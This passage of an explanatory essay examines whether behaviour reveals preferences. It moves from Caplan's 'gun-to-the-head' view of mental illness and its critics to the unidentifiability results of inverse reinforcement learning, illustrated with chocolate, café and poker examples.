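Someone with a hand tremor from Parkinson's disease, however, usually can't stop it by trying. Anxiety tends to make the tremor worse, so offering him a fortune to hold still might only make him shake more.

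We could infer from this contrast that children with tics prefer to tic unless someone pays them to stop, while the man with the tremor doesn't prefer to shake. That would be strange to say of the young people in Piacentini's trial, who spent weeks in treatment for their tics, although their parents may have enrolled them, so taking part isn't conclusive evidence of what they preferred either. But the economist Bryan Caplan defends this kind of inference for a wide range of mental disorders.

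### Caplan's case for unusual preferences

Someone might not buy a Ferrari because she can't afford one, which is a constraint, or because she wants other things more, which is a preference. *The Economics of Szasz* (Caplan, 2006) applies this distinction to illness. It builds on the psychiatrist Thomas Szasz, who argued that a psychiatric diagnosis is a moral judgement in medical language.

Caplan argues that physical illness reduces what a person can do. Someone with flu can't walk as far in a day as she could last week, however little she rests. Her preferences may change too, but she wouldn't be ill if all her abilities were at their peak and would stay there. Most mental disorders, he argues, affect only what people want. An alcoholic has an unusually strong taste for alcohol compared with work and family, and someone with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) strongly dislikes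 work and loves variety. Most people would make different trade-offs, but in Caplan's view that doesn't make these choices irrational.

To sort out unclear cases, Caplan proposes the "gun-to-the-head test". If we can change someone's behaviour purely by changing the incentives, the person was able to act differently and preferred not to. Threatening a paralysed man with a gun won't make him walk, but the same threat would make most alcoholics put down the glass. Milder incentives also work, so the test doesn't require an actual gun. Caplan cites research showing that people buy fewer hard drugs when prices rise, and that many heavy users of alcohol or drugs will abstain for a moderate payment.

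Caplan's argument is serious because it applies the same standard to everyone. We ordinarily infer that Ann likes tea from what she gives up to get it. If a psychiatrist may say that a drinker doesn't really prefer to drink, we should ask why nobody may say that a monk doesn't really prefer to keep his vows, or a mountaineer to climb. Caplan also notes that psychiatrists voted in 1973 to stop classifying homosexuality as a mental illness, although no new medical evidence had refuted the earlier view. He thinks only their moral judgement had changed.

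In *Mental Illness and Behaviorism*, Caplan later objected to being called a behaviourist who dismisses mental illness as a false category. He says his claim is that strange preferences usually explain strange behaviour better than illness does, and that his critics are the ones who can't imagine people genuinely wanting to do strange things.

Caplan admits that his test can mislead in one direction, by making a very strong preference look like an inability. Someone might value a thing so highly that she would die rather than give it up, even though she could. The man whose arm always jerks won't hold still for any amount of money. On the revealed-preference view, this behaviour looks like an infinitely strong preference for jerking, while Caplan would say of the same behaviour that the man very probably can't hold still.

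### Itches, migraines and flu

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argues in *Contra Caplan on Mental Illness* (2015) that Caplan's test is misleading in the other direction too. He compares two people who would both like to work hard. Alice has depression and ADHD. She often calls in sick, can't concentrate at work and spends her evenings in bed. Bob is an executive who normally works 14-hour days and trains for a marathon, but this week he has flu. He goes home after lunch, can't concentrate and spends his evenings in bed. Caplan would say that Alice has unusual preferences and Bob faces a constraint, although they behave in the same way.

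In *Scott Alexander on Mental Illness*, Caplan replies that flu makes him both less inclined to lift weights and unable to lift as much. Alexander considers this beside the point, because hardly anyone with flu cares how much they can lift. They mind feeling too ill to go to work, and many of them would go if threatened with a gun.

Alexander (2020) gives cleaner examples in *Contra Contra Contra Caplan On Psych*. He once had shingles without a visible rash and couldn't stop scratching himself, but if someone had threatened to shoot him, he would have sat on his hands and suffered quietly. Under the same threat, someone with a chest infection could probably hold back a cough, and someone with a migraine would leave her dark room for a loud party. By Caplan's test, these people have come to prefer scratching, coughing and sitting in the dark.

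Caplan could accept this description and reply that it is harmless, since the person with the itch really does choose to scratch. But we have to be careful about what she is choosing between. Consider three situations she might be in:

| Situation | Itch | Scratching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No |
| 2 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No |

While she has shingles, only situations 2 and 3 are available, and she chooses 2. If someone threatens her severely enough, she prefers 3 to 2 with the threat carried out, so she stops scratching. These choices don't suggest that she prefers 2 to 1, which she would almost certainly choose if she could, and would pay a doctor to get. Her scratching shows only that she prefers scratching to enduring an itch, as most of us do, and not that she has an unusual liking for scratching.

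The same reasoning explains the children with tics. If a tic relieves an unpleasant urge, a child may prefer ticcing to enduring the urge, prefer a token to the relief, and prefer having no urge to all of these. In that case, the rewards changed what the child had to give up for relief. We can learn from them how much the child would give up, but not whether the child would choose to have tics in the first place.

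Alexander thinks Caplan's distinction between preferences and constraints works only if he ignores feelings. A person threatened with a gun can stop scratching, but she can't stop feeling the itch. If feelings count, the itch is therefore a constraint, and so are an anxious person's anxiety and a depressed person's sadness. Counting only behaviour would reduce a migraine to a preference for lying in the dark and groaning.

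#### A runner and a demon

Caplan grants that some cases are grey but thinks there are few of them. He says preferences and constraints "partition logical space", because anyone who does something either wanted to do it or had to. In a later reply, *Sure, Whatever, Let's Try Another Contra Caplan On Mental Illness*, Alexander argues that preferences and constraints shade into each other. He imagines that he normally gets tired and stops running after 5 kilometres. A demon threatens to kill him unless he runs another kilometre, and with great effort he does. A second threat gets him to 7 kilometres. When the demon threatens his whole family and offers him a million dollars, he manages another 100 metres and then collapses.

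According to the gun test, he merely preferred not to run 7.1 kilometres but could not run 7.2. Alexander thinks the difficulty was obviously of the same kind at both distances and became too great. He suggests that anything that makes an action difficult and unpleasant is, in a sense, a real constraint.

The example doesn't refute Caplan, since a distinction can be useful without a sharp boundary. Economists could also describe the runner's exhaustion as a constraint that tightens with each step until he can't continue. But he didn't choose that constraint, so his stopping at 6 kilometres is evidence of the constraint as well as of how much he values running.

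Alexander admits that his own talk of constraints can also go too far. We could say that someone who chooses Pepsi over Coke is under a constraint, because she can't help disliking Coke. Caplan could say that a paralysed man is able to walk but prefers not to, whatever he is offered. Any preference can be redescribed as a constraint and any constraint as a preference, much as an observer can find a utility function for any behaviour. To decide between the descriptions, we need to know more than what the person does.

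### Wants that a person would rather not have

Caplan agrees that most depressed people don't want to be depressed. He calls this a meta-preference, a preference about which preferences to have. A depressed woman might prefer crying to working and also wish she didn't have that preference.

Alexander accepts the idea but thinks that calling both states preferences hides the difference between them. He uses "goals" for preferences that a person wants to have and "urges" for those she would rather not have. In his example, Caplan has an urge to slap himself because a machine beams it into his head. He doesn't enjoy the slapping or think it reasonable, but the urge is so strong that he never manages to resist it, and he loses his job and his friends. Alexander expects everyone to agree that Caplan would want to destroy the machine and that society should help him.

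He explains how urges can win by borrowing a model from research on lampreys, which are eel-like fish. Different parts of the brain propose plans and back each one with an amount of dopamine, and another part carries out the plan with the strongest backing. Alexander doesn't claim that this is exactly true of humans. He uses it to follow an imagined drinker, with invented numbers for the strength of each side:

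| What has happened | Staying sober | Drinking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 100 | 200 | Drinks |
| He takes a drug that reduces craving and joins Alcoholics Anonymous | 120 | 180 | Drinks |
| A therapist makes his love for his family more vivid, and his boss threatens to fire him | 150 | 180 | Drinks |
| He stakes $20,000 on staying sober and reads a book about self-control | 190 | 180 | Stays sober |
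| A friend dies, and he stops going to meetings | 170 | 200 | Drinks |

The drinker responds to incentives with or without a threat, and a gun would add a very strong incentive not to drink. Alexander concludes that we can infer little about an ordinary evening from the drinker's staying sober at gunpoint.

However, the drinker in the model always carries out the plan with the higher score, so the model doesn't show that he fails to do what he prefers. If preferences are total rankings, as Hausman holds, he prefers drinking whenever he drinks. Alexander's distinction instead divides a person's preferences into two groups according to what she thinks of them. This matters if we want to help someone, and it makes it harder to argue that she is content because she is getting what she prefers.

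It also has awkward consequences, as Alexander acknowledges. A gay man in a strict religious community may wish he were straight, and a person of normal weight may wish that hunger didn't stop her from becoming extremely thin. Caplan similarly asks whether gay teenagers who would take a pill to become straight are ill. Alexander answers that calling something a disease always involves a value judgement, even for cancer, where nearly everyone agrees. But we can say what these people prefer without settling what counts as a disease. An accurate description of the gay man includes both his attraction to men and his wish that he didn't have it.

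#### Are they telling the truth?

Caplan has another explanation for why so few alcoholics say they prefer drinking to their families. Expressing regret is a good way to avoid blame. He compares them to people who say they can't come to a party when they mean they don't want to. They are avoiding an ugly way of putting it rather than telling elaborate lies.

This is a fair warning about relying on what people say. But Alexander describes a man who stays sober for three years, attends meetings three times a week, gets drunk after one terrible day, and is so ashamed that he tries to kill himself. Someone would be very unlikely to do all this merely to keep up appearances. Caplan replies that people often feel remorse about things they chose to do, and cites Judas, who hanged himself after betraying Jesus. He is right, and so regret doesn't prove that someone was unable to act differently. But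 attending meetings for years is also behaviour, and it took a great deal of time and effort. Anyone who infers preferences from what people give up should count it as evidence that the man wants to be sober.

### Limits on control

In Alexander's model, people always take the action with the strongest backing. Sripada (2022), in *Mental Disorders Involve Limits on Control, Not Extreme Preferences*, argues that human minds don't work that way, so what we do can differ from what we most want. Caplan's view depends on what Sripada calls the Law of Desire, the claim that people acting intentionally always do what they are most strongly motivated to do. If the law is true, a woman who washes her hands for the thirteenth time in a row, until the skin cracks, must want to do so more than anything else.

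Sripada thinks the mind produces a stream of spontaneous tendencies, which he calls pulses. They include shifts of attention, habits, memories, cravings and thoughts. A pulse leads to action unless something stops it, and people can often stop it for the sake of their goals. But this control is limited, so some pulses lead to action anyway.

In one simple laboratory task, a person sees a series of letters and must press a button for every letter except X. If nine letters in ten are not X, she gets into the habit of pressing and has to restrain herself when an X appears. If she sometimes presses anyway, it would be odd to say that for a moment she preferred to get it wrong, because she was trying to get it right.

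This example also shows a general weakness in the gun test. If we offered her a large reward for accuracy, she might concentrate harder and make fewer mistakes. That wouldn't show that she had chosen her earlier mistakes or preferred to make them. At most, she had chosen how much effort to put in.

Sripada's explanation of ADHD is roughly that someone with the disorder can ignore most distractions, but she meets so many that a small failure rate adds up. Suppose that 300 things a day compete for her attention and she resists each one 99% of the time. She will be distracted three times a day on average, and her chance of getting through a day without a lapse is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. For someone who resists 99.9% of the time, the chance is about 74%. If we put a gun to the first person's head and watched her resist one distraction, we would learn almost nothing, because she would probably have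 resisted it anyway.

Compulsions in obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) have a different explanation. A person with OCD can resist almost any single urge to wash her hands, but the urges may come hundreds of times a day for years. Resisting them is unpleasant and uses mental capacities she needs for planning and solving problems. Sripada argues that she gives in because of the total burden of resisting, which a brief threat doesn't reproduce.

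His case is stronger for ADHD than for OCD. An economist could say that the woman with OCD prefers washing to the burden of resisting. Caplan's framework can accommodate that, provided he accepts that she might give up even more never to have the urges, like the person with shingles. A lapse of attention is harder to treat this way, because the attention of the woman with ADHD moves from the lecture to the clock before she has compared them.

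#### Why go to the clinic?

Sripada also asks why people with ADHD, depression or OCD go to clinics month after month for demanding treatment. If a woman with ADHD prefers chasing variety to being organised, she seems to be working hard to get rid of something she likes. Caplan might say she is responding to social pressure. Sripada replies that her options should then include the social consequences, so she prefers either variety with the trouble it causes or being organised without the trouble. In the first case she has no reason to be at the clinic, and in the second she could simply stop chasing variety.

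He argues that appealing to meta-preferences doesn't help. If the depressed woman most prefers to stay in bed, it is unclear why she keeps going to the clinic to change that preference. If she most prefers to stop wanting to stay in bed, then staying in bed isn't what she most prefers.

Sripada's two options leave out one possible defence. Someone who hates washing dishes may leave them in the sink and also save up for a dishwasher. She prefers leaving the dishes dirty to washing them by hand, but prefers having a machine wash them to either. Similarly, a woman might find concentrating so unpleasant that she gives in to distraction, and take medication because it makes concentrating easier. Her visits to the clinic are then consistent with decision theory. But this defence gives up the claim that she has a taste for disorganisation. She prefers being organised, and differs from other people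 in how hard she finds it.

Caplan could also say that her preferences change, so that she wants treatment on Monday and distraction on Tuesday. In 2006 he rejected explanations of this kind for most mental disorders. He argued that they might fit a moderate drug user who says he wants to quit, but not an addict who wants only to be left alone with his habit. Alexander replies that most people with mental disorders want to get rid of them, or at least of the worst parts, so the moderate user is the typical case. He grants that some drinkers don't want help, though he suspects many would accept it if it offered something that worked as well as alcohol.

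### Threats and beliefs

Changing a person's incentives can change what she does without changing what she wants or believes. This is clearest with delusions, which Caplan also regards mainly as preferences. He suggests that some people relax their ordinary standards of evidence because they enjoy believing they are important. He notes that patients often stop expressing strange beliefs to avoid unpleasant treatment, and that the mathematician John Nash behaved more normally to get out of hospital.

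Alexander replies that he sincerely believes Greenland is in the northern hemisphere, but would say it was wherever his captors liked if they threatened him with electric shocks. The threat would change what he said but not what he believed. Caplan anticipated this objection, arguing that if Nash had really been compelled to see himself as godlike, he would have expected to be able to free himself at any moment and would have had no reason to deceive a psychiatrist.

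That would follow if a delusion spread consistently through everything a person believed. But Caplan quotes Nash's biographer, who reports that Nash could have correctly given the year and said who was in the White House. He might also have known who could discharge him while still believing that he was godlike. We can't tell from Nash's behaviour whether he had chosen his beliefs unless we know how they fitted together.

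A threat can also fail because of what someone believes. Alexander describes a man with psychosis who attacks police officers because he thinks he is invincible, and doesn't stop when they warn him they will shoot. From the test alone, we would conclude that he probably couldn't stop, or that he preferred attacking them to staying alive. A better explanation is that he didn't believe he would die. Like Tony, who went to the wrong restaurant, he may have ordinary preferences and a false belief.

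### Do patients choose consistently?

Caplan also argues that people with severe mental illness typically have transitive preferences, though economists often assume their preferences are inconsistent. He says their preferences are usually more definite and predictable than other people's. Someone with antisocial personality disorder, for instance, doesn't try to balance his own interests against anyone else's. Caplan makes exceptions for Alzheimer's disease and dissociative identity disorder, once known as multiple personality disorder.

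Predictability is weak evidence, since the jammed vending machine was also predictable. Caplan's better evidence comes from token economies, hospital programmes that pay patients in tokens for washing, joining group activities or following ward rules. Patients can spend the tokens on snacks, magazines or permission to leave the ward. Caplan cites a review by Paul Stuve and Julian Salinas, which found that such programmes improve hygiene and participation, and can reduce screaming, ritual behaviour and delusional talk.

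A patient who washes to earn a magazine is responding to consequences, which rocks and tremors don't do. So the programmes are good evidence that even very ill patients want things like magazines. They are much weaker evidence about whether patients want to scream or perform rituals, because a patient who suppresses a ritual for a token may be like the child who suppresses a tic. And patients who talk less about their delusions may still believe them.

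Economists have also tested patients' purchases for consistency. For *A Test of Consumer Demand Theory Using Observations of Individual Consumer Purchases* (1973), Raymond Battalio and colleagues changed the relative prices of goods in a psychiatric ward's token economy and recorded what each patient bought. Allowing for small measurement errors, the purchases were mostly consistent with maximising some utility function. The patients could therefore trade goods off against each other in an orderly way, even though they were ill enough to be kept in hospital.

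That counts against the view that severe mental illness generally leaves people without coherent preferences, but it doesn't show that patients prefer their symptoms. The researchers tested how patients spent their tokens, and a woman can have perfectly consistent tastes in sweets and cigarettes while hating the voices she hears. Similarly, a man with Tourette syndrome might choose his groceries consistently while jerking his head throughout the shopping trip.

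Some injuries do make choices less consistent. In *Ventromedial Frontal Lobe Damage Disrupts Value Maximization in Humans*, Nathalie Camille and colleagues (2011) studied people with damage to a low, central part of the front of the brain that responds to the value of options. These people violated the consistency condition GARP more often than healthy people when choosing between bundles of goods.

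The damage may have disturbed the preferences themselves, so that a patient's ranking changed from one choice to the next. Or the ranking may have survived while the patient became worse at consulting it, as someone might press the wrong button under time pressure. Either would produce the same violations. Even if the first explanation is right, a patient who chooses inconsistently between similar bundles may still reliably prefer food to hunger. The result still links orderly choice to a particular part of the brain, so researchers can study that part as well as the choices.

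## Why behaviour does not settle which preferences a system has

Even when a system plainly has preferences, we still have to find out what they are. Computer scientists call one version of this task inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, we start with a reward, which is a number for each action in each state, and look for the policy with the highest total reward. Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring the reward from the policy.

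*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the first algorithms for inferring rewards from behaviour. Ng and Russell assumed that the observed policy is optimal, and still found that far too many rewards fit it. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, just as a constant utility function fits any behaviour. Many less trivial rewards also fit the observed policy.

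Suppose a mouse can move freely between a kitchen, a hall and a garden, and always runs to the kitchen and stays there. If the reward depends only on the room, this policy is optimal whenever the kitchen's reward is at least as high as the other two. Rewards of 5 for the kitchen, 3 for the hall and 1 for the garden fit, but so do 5, 1 and 3. Ng and Russell described the set of rewards that fit a policy, then added rules for choosing one. They favoured rewards under which the policy clearly beats the alternatives. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that they also penalised rewards that are non-zero in many states. With a moderate penalty, the mouse gets a positive reward for the kitchen and zero for the other rooms. This implies that the mouse is indifferent between the hall and the garden, although nobody has seen it choose between them.

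### Three readings of a woman who takes chocolate

People make mistakes, so their policies often aren't optimal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which is whatever process turns a reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and bad habits. A planner and a reward are compatible with the observed policy π if

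p(R) = π.

The observer knows π and has to work out both p and R. Suppose a woman takes a chocolate whenever someone offers her one. At least three pairs are compatible with this:

| Reading | Reward for taking it | Reward for leaving it | What the planner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking | 1 | 0 | Picks the action with the highest reward |
| Perverse | −1 | 0 | Picks the action with the lowest reward |
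| Habit | 0 | 0 | Takes the chocolate whatever the rewards are |

Offering her more choices doesn't settle which reading is right. Suppose she will buy a chocolate for £2 but not for £4. On the liking reading, a chocolate might be worth 3 and a pound 1. Buying then earns 3 − 2 = 1 at the lower price and 3 − 4 = −1 at the higher one, and not buying earns 0. On the perverse reading, she dislikes chocolate and likes losing money, so buying earns −1 at £2 and 1 at £4. Since she always picks the worse option, she buys at £2 and refuses at £4. On the habit reading, her habit depends on the price.

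Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. They prove this in one line, by choosing the planner that produces the observed policy whatever reward it receives. The woman might care only about chess, but have a planner that makes her choose chocolate whatever she cares about.

The theorem assumes that the observer knows how the environment works and what the person would do in every state, so she could learn nothing more by watching. (The person always does the same thing in the same state, but a state can include the whole history.) However, the theorem allows any planner, and the observer knows nothing about how the person's brain produces the policy. Anyone who wants to avoid the conclusion has to either restrict the possible planners or add information about the brain.

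Choosing the wrong reading could do harm. Suppose a friend must decide whether to give the woman chocolate, and she gets 1 if the decision suits her and −1 if it doesn't. A wrong guess leaves her 2 worse off than a right one. Tossing a coin leaves her 1 worse off on average, whether she loves chocolate or hates it, and no other approach has a better worst case. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general result of this kind. Whatever a helper who knows nothing about the reward does, there is some reward for which the loss is at least half the largest possible.

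### Why the simplest reading may be the wrong one

The perverse and habit readings seem contrived, and scientists usually avoid contrived explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. They argue that this measure doesn't favour the sensible pair, meaning one that matches our ordinary judgements about what a person wants and where she goes wrong.

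Suppose the shortest program for the sensible pair takes 1,000,000 bits. Running the planner on the reward gives the woman's policy, and the instructions for this might take another 100 bits. Setting the reward to zero and adding a planner that always returns this policy might take 100 more. The habit reading would then need at most 1,000,200 bits. It may need far fewer, because a shorter program may produce her behaviour without involving her tastes.

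The same argument applies to a reward of 1 for whatever she does, which is how Shah represented the twitching arm. It also applies to the negative of that reward, paired with a planner that picks the worst action. Reversing both the sensible reward and the sensible planner adds only two minus signs, so a preference for simplicity gives us little reason to think that she likes chocolate rather than hates it.

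A critic could reply that a small difference in length can matter a lot. If each extra bit halves a pair's probability, a sensible pair that is 10 bits shorter than its rival is about 1,000 times as likely. And if the shortest way to produce the woman's behaviour is to run her planner on her reward, the habit reading has to contain the sensible pair plus some extra instructions.

This is a good objection to the habit reading if people's behaviour has such a compact source. Armstrong and Mindermann think it doesn't, but they present this as a conjecture, not as part of the proof. They point out that a sensible pair has to specify every bias precisely. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account of the woman's tastes would have to include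 the size of this effect for her. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. So a person's behaviour may not contain enough information to single out the sensible pair.

The objection is weaker against the perverse reading. "Pick the largest" and "pick the smallest" are about equally long in most programming languages, so program length may not favour either reading. We could design a language in which the sensible pair is shortest, but only if we already knew which pair that was.

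Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't rule out the habit reading, because a planner that ignores the reward runs as fast as the policy itself. Oesterheld's prior avoids the problem only because he assumes the imagined chooser is roughly rational, which nearly fixes the planner in advance.

### Different beliefs behind the same preferences

In 2000 the philosopher Lyle Zynda showed that a person's beliefs are ambiguous in a similar way. Suppose a man thinks there is a 0.7 probability of rain. Taking an umbrella has a utility of 5 if it rains and 3 if it doesn't, and leaving it at home has a utility of 0 if it rains and 10 if it doesn't. The expected utility of taking it is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 3 = 4.4, and that of leaving it is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 = 3, so he takes it.

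We can replace each probability P with a degree of belief equal to 9P + 1. His degree of belief is then 7.3 in rain and 3.7 in dry weather. These aren't probabilities, since they don't add up to 1. Suppose he also uses a different rule to combine them with utilities, subtracting 1 from each degree of belief before multiplying. Taking the umbrella then scores 6.3 × 5 + 2.7 × 3 = 39.6, and leaving it scores 2.7 × 10 = 27. Every score is nine times the old one, so he ranks every possible act as before.

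Savage's theorem gives a person a unique probability function only if we assume that he maximises expected utility. We can't tell from his preferences whether he does that or follows the other rule. But this doesn't show that his degrees of belief are unreal, any more than the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit shows that temperature is unreal. In *Realism and representations in decision theory*, Elliott builds on Zynda's example to ask when two such representations describe different psychologies and when they are the same description in different notation. The man is more confident of rain than of dry weather on both scales. He is more than twice as confident on one (0.7 against 0.3) but slightly less than twice as confident on the other (7.3 against 3.7). Anyone who thinks "twice as confident" describes something in his mind needs evidence other than his choices.

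How much this matters depends on what we think utilities are. Wedgwood's *Must rational intentions maximize utility?* distinguishes two views. Formalists think that the only psychological facts about preference are facts about how a person ranks alternatives, and that a utility function is a convenient way to describe the ranking. Psychological realists think that the strength of a preference is a further fact about the mind. Formalists can accept both of Zynda's descriptions, while realists can say that one is wrong but need some other way to find out which.

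The perverse reading of the woman's choice of chocolate might also be only a change of notation. If a preference is whatever leads a person to seek something out, a "dislike" that reliably makes her take chocolate is just a liking with a different label. This reply is strong if preferences are defined entirely by their effects on choice, but weaker if they have other typical effects, such as pleasure at getting what we want. The perverse reading would then also imply that each chocolate disappoints her.

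### What remains unknown when the planner is known

Most researchers avoid these problems by assuming a planner. They commonly assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value. Suppose the woman takes the chocolate eight times out of ten. If this is her planner, the value of taking the chocolate exceeds the value of leaving it by log(0.8 ÷ 0.2), or about 1.39. A constant reward of zero no longer fits, because it would lead her to take the chocolate only half the time. We can infer how much she likes chocolate from her occasional refusals, which we couldn't do if she always took it.

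Rawat and Rust (2026) write in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that economists developed the same formula separately but explained the refusals differently. In their models, the chooser always does what is best for her but knows things that the observer doesn't. The woman might have a toothache on the two days when she refuses. In the other account, she refuses at random. Both accounts give the same probabilities, so her choices alone can't show whether refusing was a mistake.

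Even with a known planner, many rewards remain possible if actions have later consequences. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the general result. Attach any number Φ(s) to each state s, and let γ be the weight of each step relative to the one before. If an action leads from s to s′, the reward

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γΦ(s′)

produces the same behaviour as r. (If the next state is uncertain, we use the average value of Φ.) The added numbers cancel out over a sequence of actions, except for the one attached to the starting state, which is the same whatever the person does.

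Suppose a woman can be at home or in a café, and γ is 0.9. Here are three rewards that this formula connects:

| Action | Likes being in the café | Hates setting out | Enjoys choosing the café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Go to the café | 0 | −9 | 0.9 |
| Stay in the café | 1 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Go home | 1 | 11 | 0 |

Under all three rewards, she earns a total of 9 if she goes from home to the café and stays there, 0.9 if she comes straight back, and 0 if she never leaves home. She therefore behaves the same way under each, but the three rewards imply very different things about what she likes.

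The reason, given in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025), is that a noisily rational person's behaviour depends only on differences between the values of actions in the same state. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to more general sets of states and actions, and adds that we can't identify rewards in situations that never arise. If the woman can never get to the opera, we can't learn from her behaviour what she would think of it.

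Researchers can choose one reward by convention, for example by setting the reward of one action to zero in every state. If they do this for staying at home and going home, they get the last column of the table, in which she enjoys walking to the café. This makes calculation easier but provides no evidence that she enjoys the walk. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors* (2025) considers favouring rewards that are mostly zero. Here that would exclude the woman who hates setting out but leave the other two tied, because each has two nonzero rewards.

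Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show that we can recover a noisily rational person's reward, apart from a constant, if we see her act on it with two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. Suppose someone blocks the road, so that setting out leaves the woman at home. If she likes being in the café, she no longer cares whether she sets out. If she hates setting out, she stays in, and if she enjoys choosing the café, she keeps trying. If she instead became more impatient, with her discount factor γ falling to 0.5, her total reward for going to the café and staying would be 1 if she likes being there, but −7 if she hates setting out.

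Other people can make the problem harder, because in a game what is best for one player depends on what the other does. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) shows that an observer who sees only one fixed pair of policies sometimes can't recover the exact reward. The paper's more modest aim is to find a reward that leads to approximately the same strategic behaviour.

The methods can still be useful despite these limits. Rawat and Rust describe a project that used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24%. If several rewards lead to the same good advice about routes, nobody needs to know which is right. But the results depend on the assumed model of how drivers plan. If most drivers choose a road because they wrongly believe it is faster,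 the method may overestimate how much they value its scenery.

### New circumstances, words and second thoughts

Varied environments can distinguish the three women in the café example because all three have the same known planner, but not the three readings of the chocolate, because each reading already accounts for what the woman would do in every circumstance. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong illustrates this with a very simple agent that repeatedly presses a left-hand button. If an outsider presses a third button, X, the agent switches to the right-hand button, and pressing X again switches it back.

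X may resemble coercive brain surgery if the agent wants to press the left-hand button, or free it from an annoying obligation if it wants to press the right-hand one. X might also change which button gives the agent pleasure, so that it always does what it wants. A reader added that the agent might not care about any of the buttons. All of these descriptions fit, even though we know the agent's entire program and can predict every press.

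Asking a person what she wants provides another kind of evidence, but only if, as with the fruit swapper, her answers report what she prefers. If the chocolate eater says she loves chocolate, a supporter of the perverse reading can say that she also picks the least accurate answer. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that the order of questions affects how people judge their own values. But if we can trust the chocolate eater's answers, a short conversation can reveal things that would take a vast number of choices to discover, such as that she cares more about being polite to her host than about the taste.

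Suppose she eats the chocolate, says she wishes she hadn't, and asks a friend to hide the box. Her request and her eating support different conclusions about what she wants. The friend might trust the request because she made it calmly and it concerns the whole week, just as we might trust a young person who seeks treatment for his tics. That assumes her calm decisions are better evidence of her preferences than her immediate ones, which is often reasonable. But she might have asked only because a relative had made a cruel remark about her weight.

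Self-defeating trades, like the fruit swapper's, could also reveal a mistake. One reader of Armstrong's essay imagines someone who loses one token of a certain type in a circle of trades, but later gives up a different token to get ten of that type. She may be ignoring small losses until they add up, though we again have to assume that she doesn't enjoy trading for its own sake.

### A poker player's reasons

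Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that looking inside a person might help, and give an example from poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat it only if he holds the two remaining tens, which would give him four of a kind. This is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand, and the player with the better cards wins the money.

A poker player who calls Bob's bet might want the money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she might be attracted to Bob and hope to flatter him by losing, and call because his confidence convinces her that he has the tens he needs to beat her. These two preferences are exact opposites, but both lead her to call because each comes with a different belief about who will win.

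Armstrong and Mindermann write a short program for each version of Alice. One program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. An observer who could read Alice's program would know what she wants, even if the two programs had produced the same action in every hand so far.

However, this works only if the quantity labelled "chance of winning" represents Alice's chance of winning. If it represents her chance of losing, the opposite conclusion follows. A brain has no labels, so a neuroscientist would first have to find out what its states represent. The neuroscientist could check whether a state changes when Alice sees a better card, or affects how much Alice is willing to bet, but would still have to assume that beliefs and preferences affect behaviour in roughly the usual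 way.

If Alice is human, we could also watch her play when she knows Bob's cards. If she folds winning hands, she probably wants him to win. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this would work in practice, but point out that we already make many assumptions when we interpret other people.

### Allowing for typical mistakes

Some of these assumptions concern the mistakes people usually make. If someone pays more for chocolate after seeing a high number, we treat this as a bias because we assume the number is irrelevant to how much she wants chocolate. But what she pays fits equally well with a preference for paying more after seeing high numbers.

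Suppose a woman orders fruit a week in advance but takes chocolate when it is in front of her. She seems to want different things on different days if we assume she makes only random errors, but she may prefer fruit throughout if we assume she gives too much weight to immediate pleasure. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work by Owain Evans and colleagues that estimates preferences together with such biases. This approach can correct for systematic mistakes that we would misinterpret if we assumed only random errors, but only if the researchers have included the right bias in their model. They must also judge that valuing immediate pleasure so highly is a mistake and not part of what she wants.

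Studies of other people could provide an estimate of the size of a typical error, but the researchers who ran them also had to decide what the participants wanted before counting any choices as errors.

### Does the deciding assumption already attribute a preference?

One assumption is enough to choose among the three readings of the chocolate eater: she gets what she wants more successfully than someone acting at random would. A random chooser would take half the chocolates, which gives the following averages for each offer:

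| Reading | The woman | A random chooser | Does she do better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Perverse | −1 | −0.5 | No |
| Habit | 0 | 0 | No |

Suppose we require that a system's actions satisfy its preferences better than random actions would. We could then rule out the reading on which the system dislikes what it acts to bring about, and keep the one on which it likes it. A reader of Armstrong's essay proposed a constraint like this, and another replied that human actions might be making a terrible future more likely than random actions would. If so, the constraint would force us to conclude that people want that future.

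Armstrong replied that a few obvious constraints exclude many rewards but still leave a great many wrong ones. The reader wasn't convinced that simple constraints would fail, and Armstrong asked to see them stated precisely. The chocolate example has only three readings, but for a whole human life many rewards could pass the test, including some that treat a common means, such as money, as what people ultimately want.

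The assumption implies that the woman wants something, because nobody can do better than chance if every outcome has the same reward. This excludes the habit reading, although the assumption doesn't directly attribute a taste for chocolate to her. If we made the same assumption about a rock, and counted rolling away as something it could have done, we would have to conclude that the rock wants something too. The assumption is therefore useful only for systems that we already believe have preferences.

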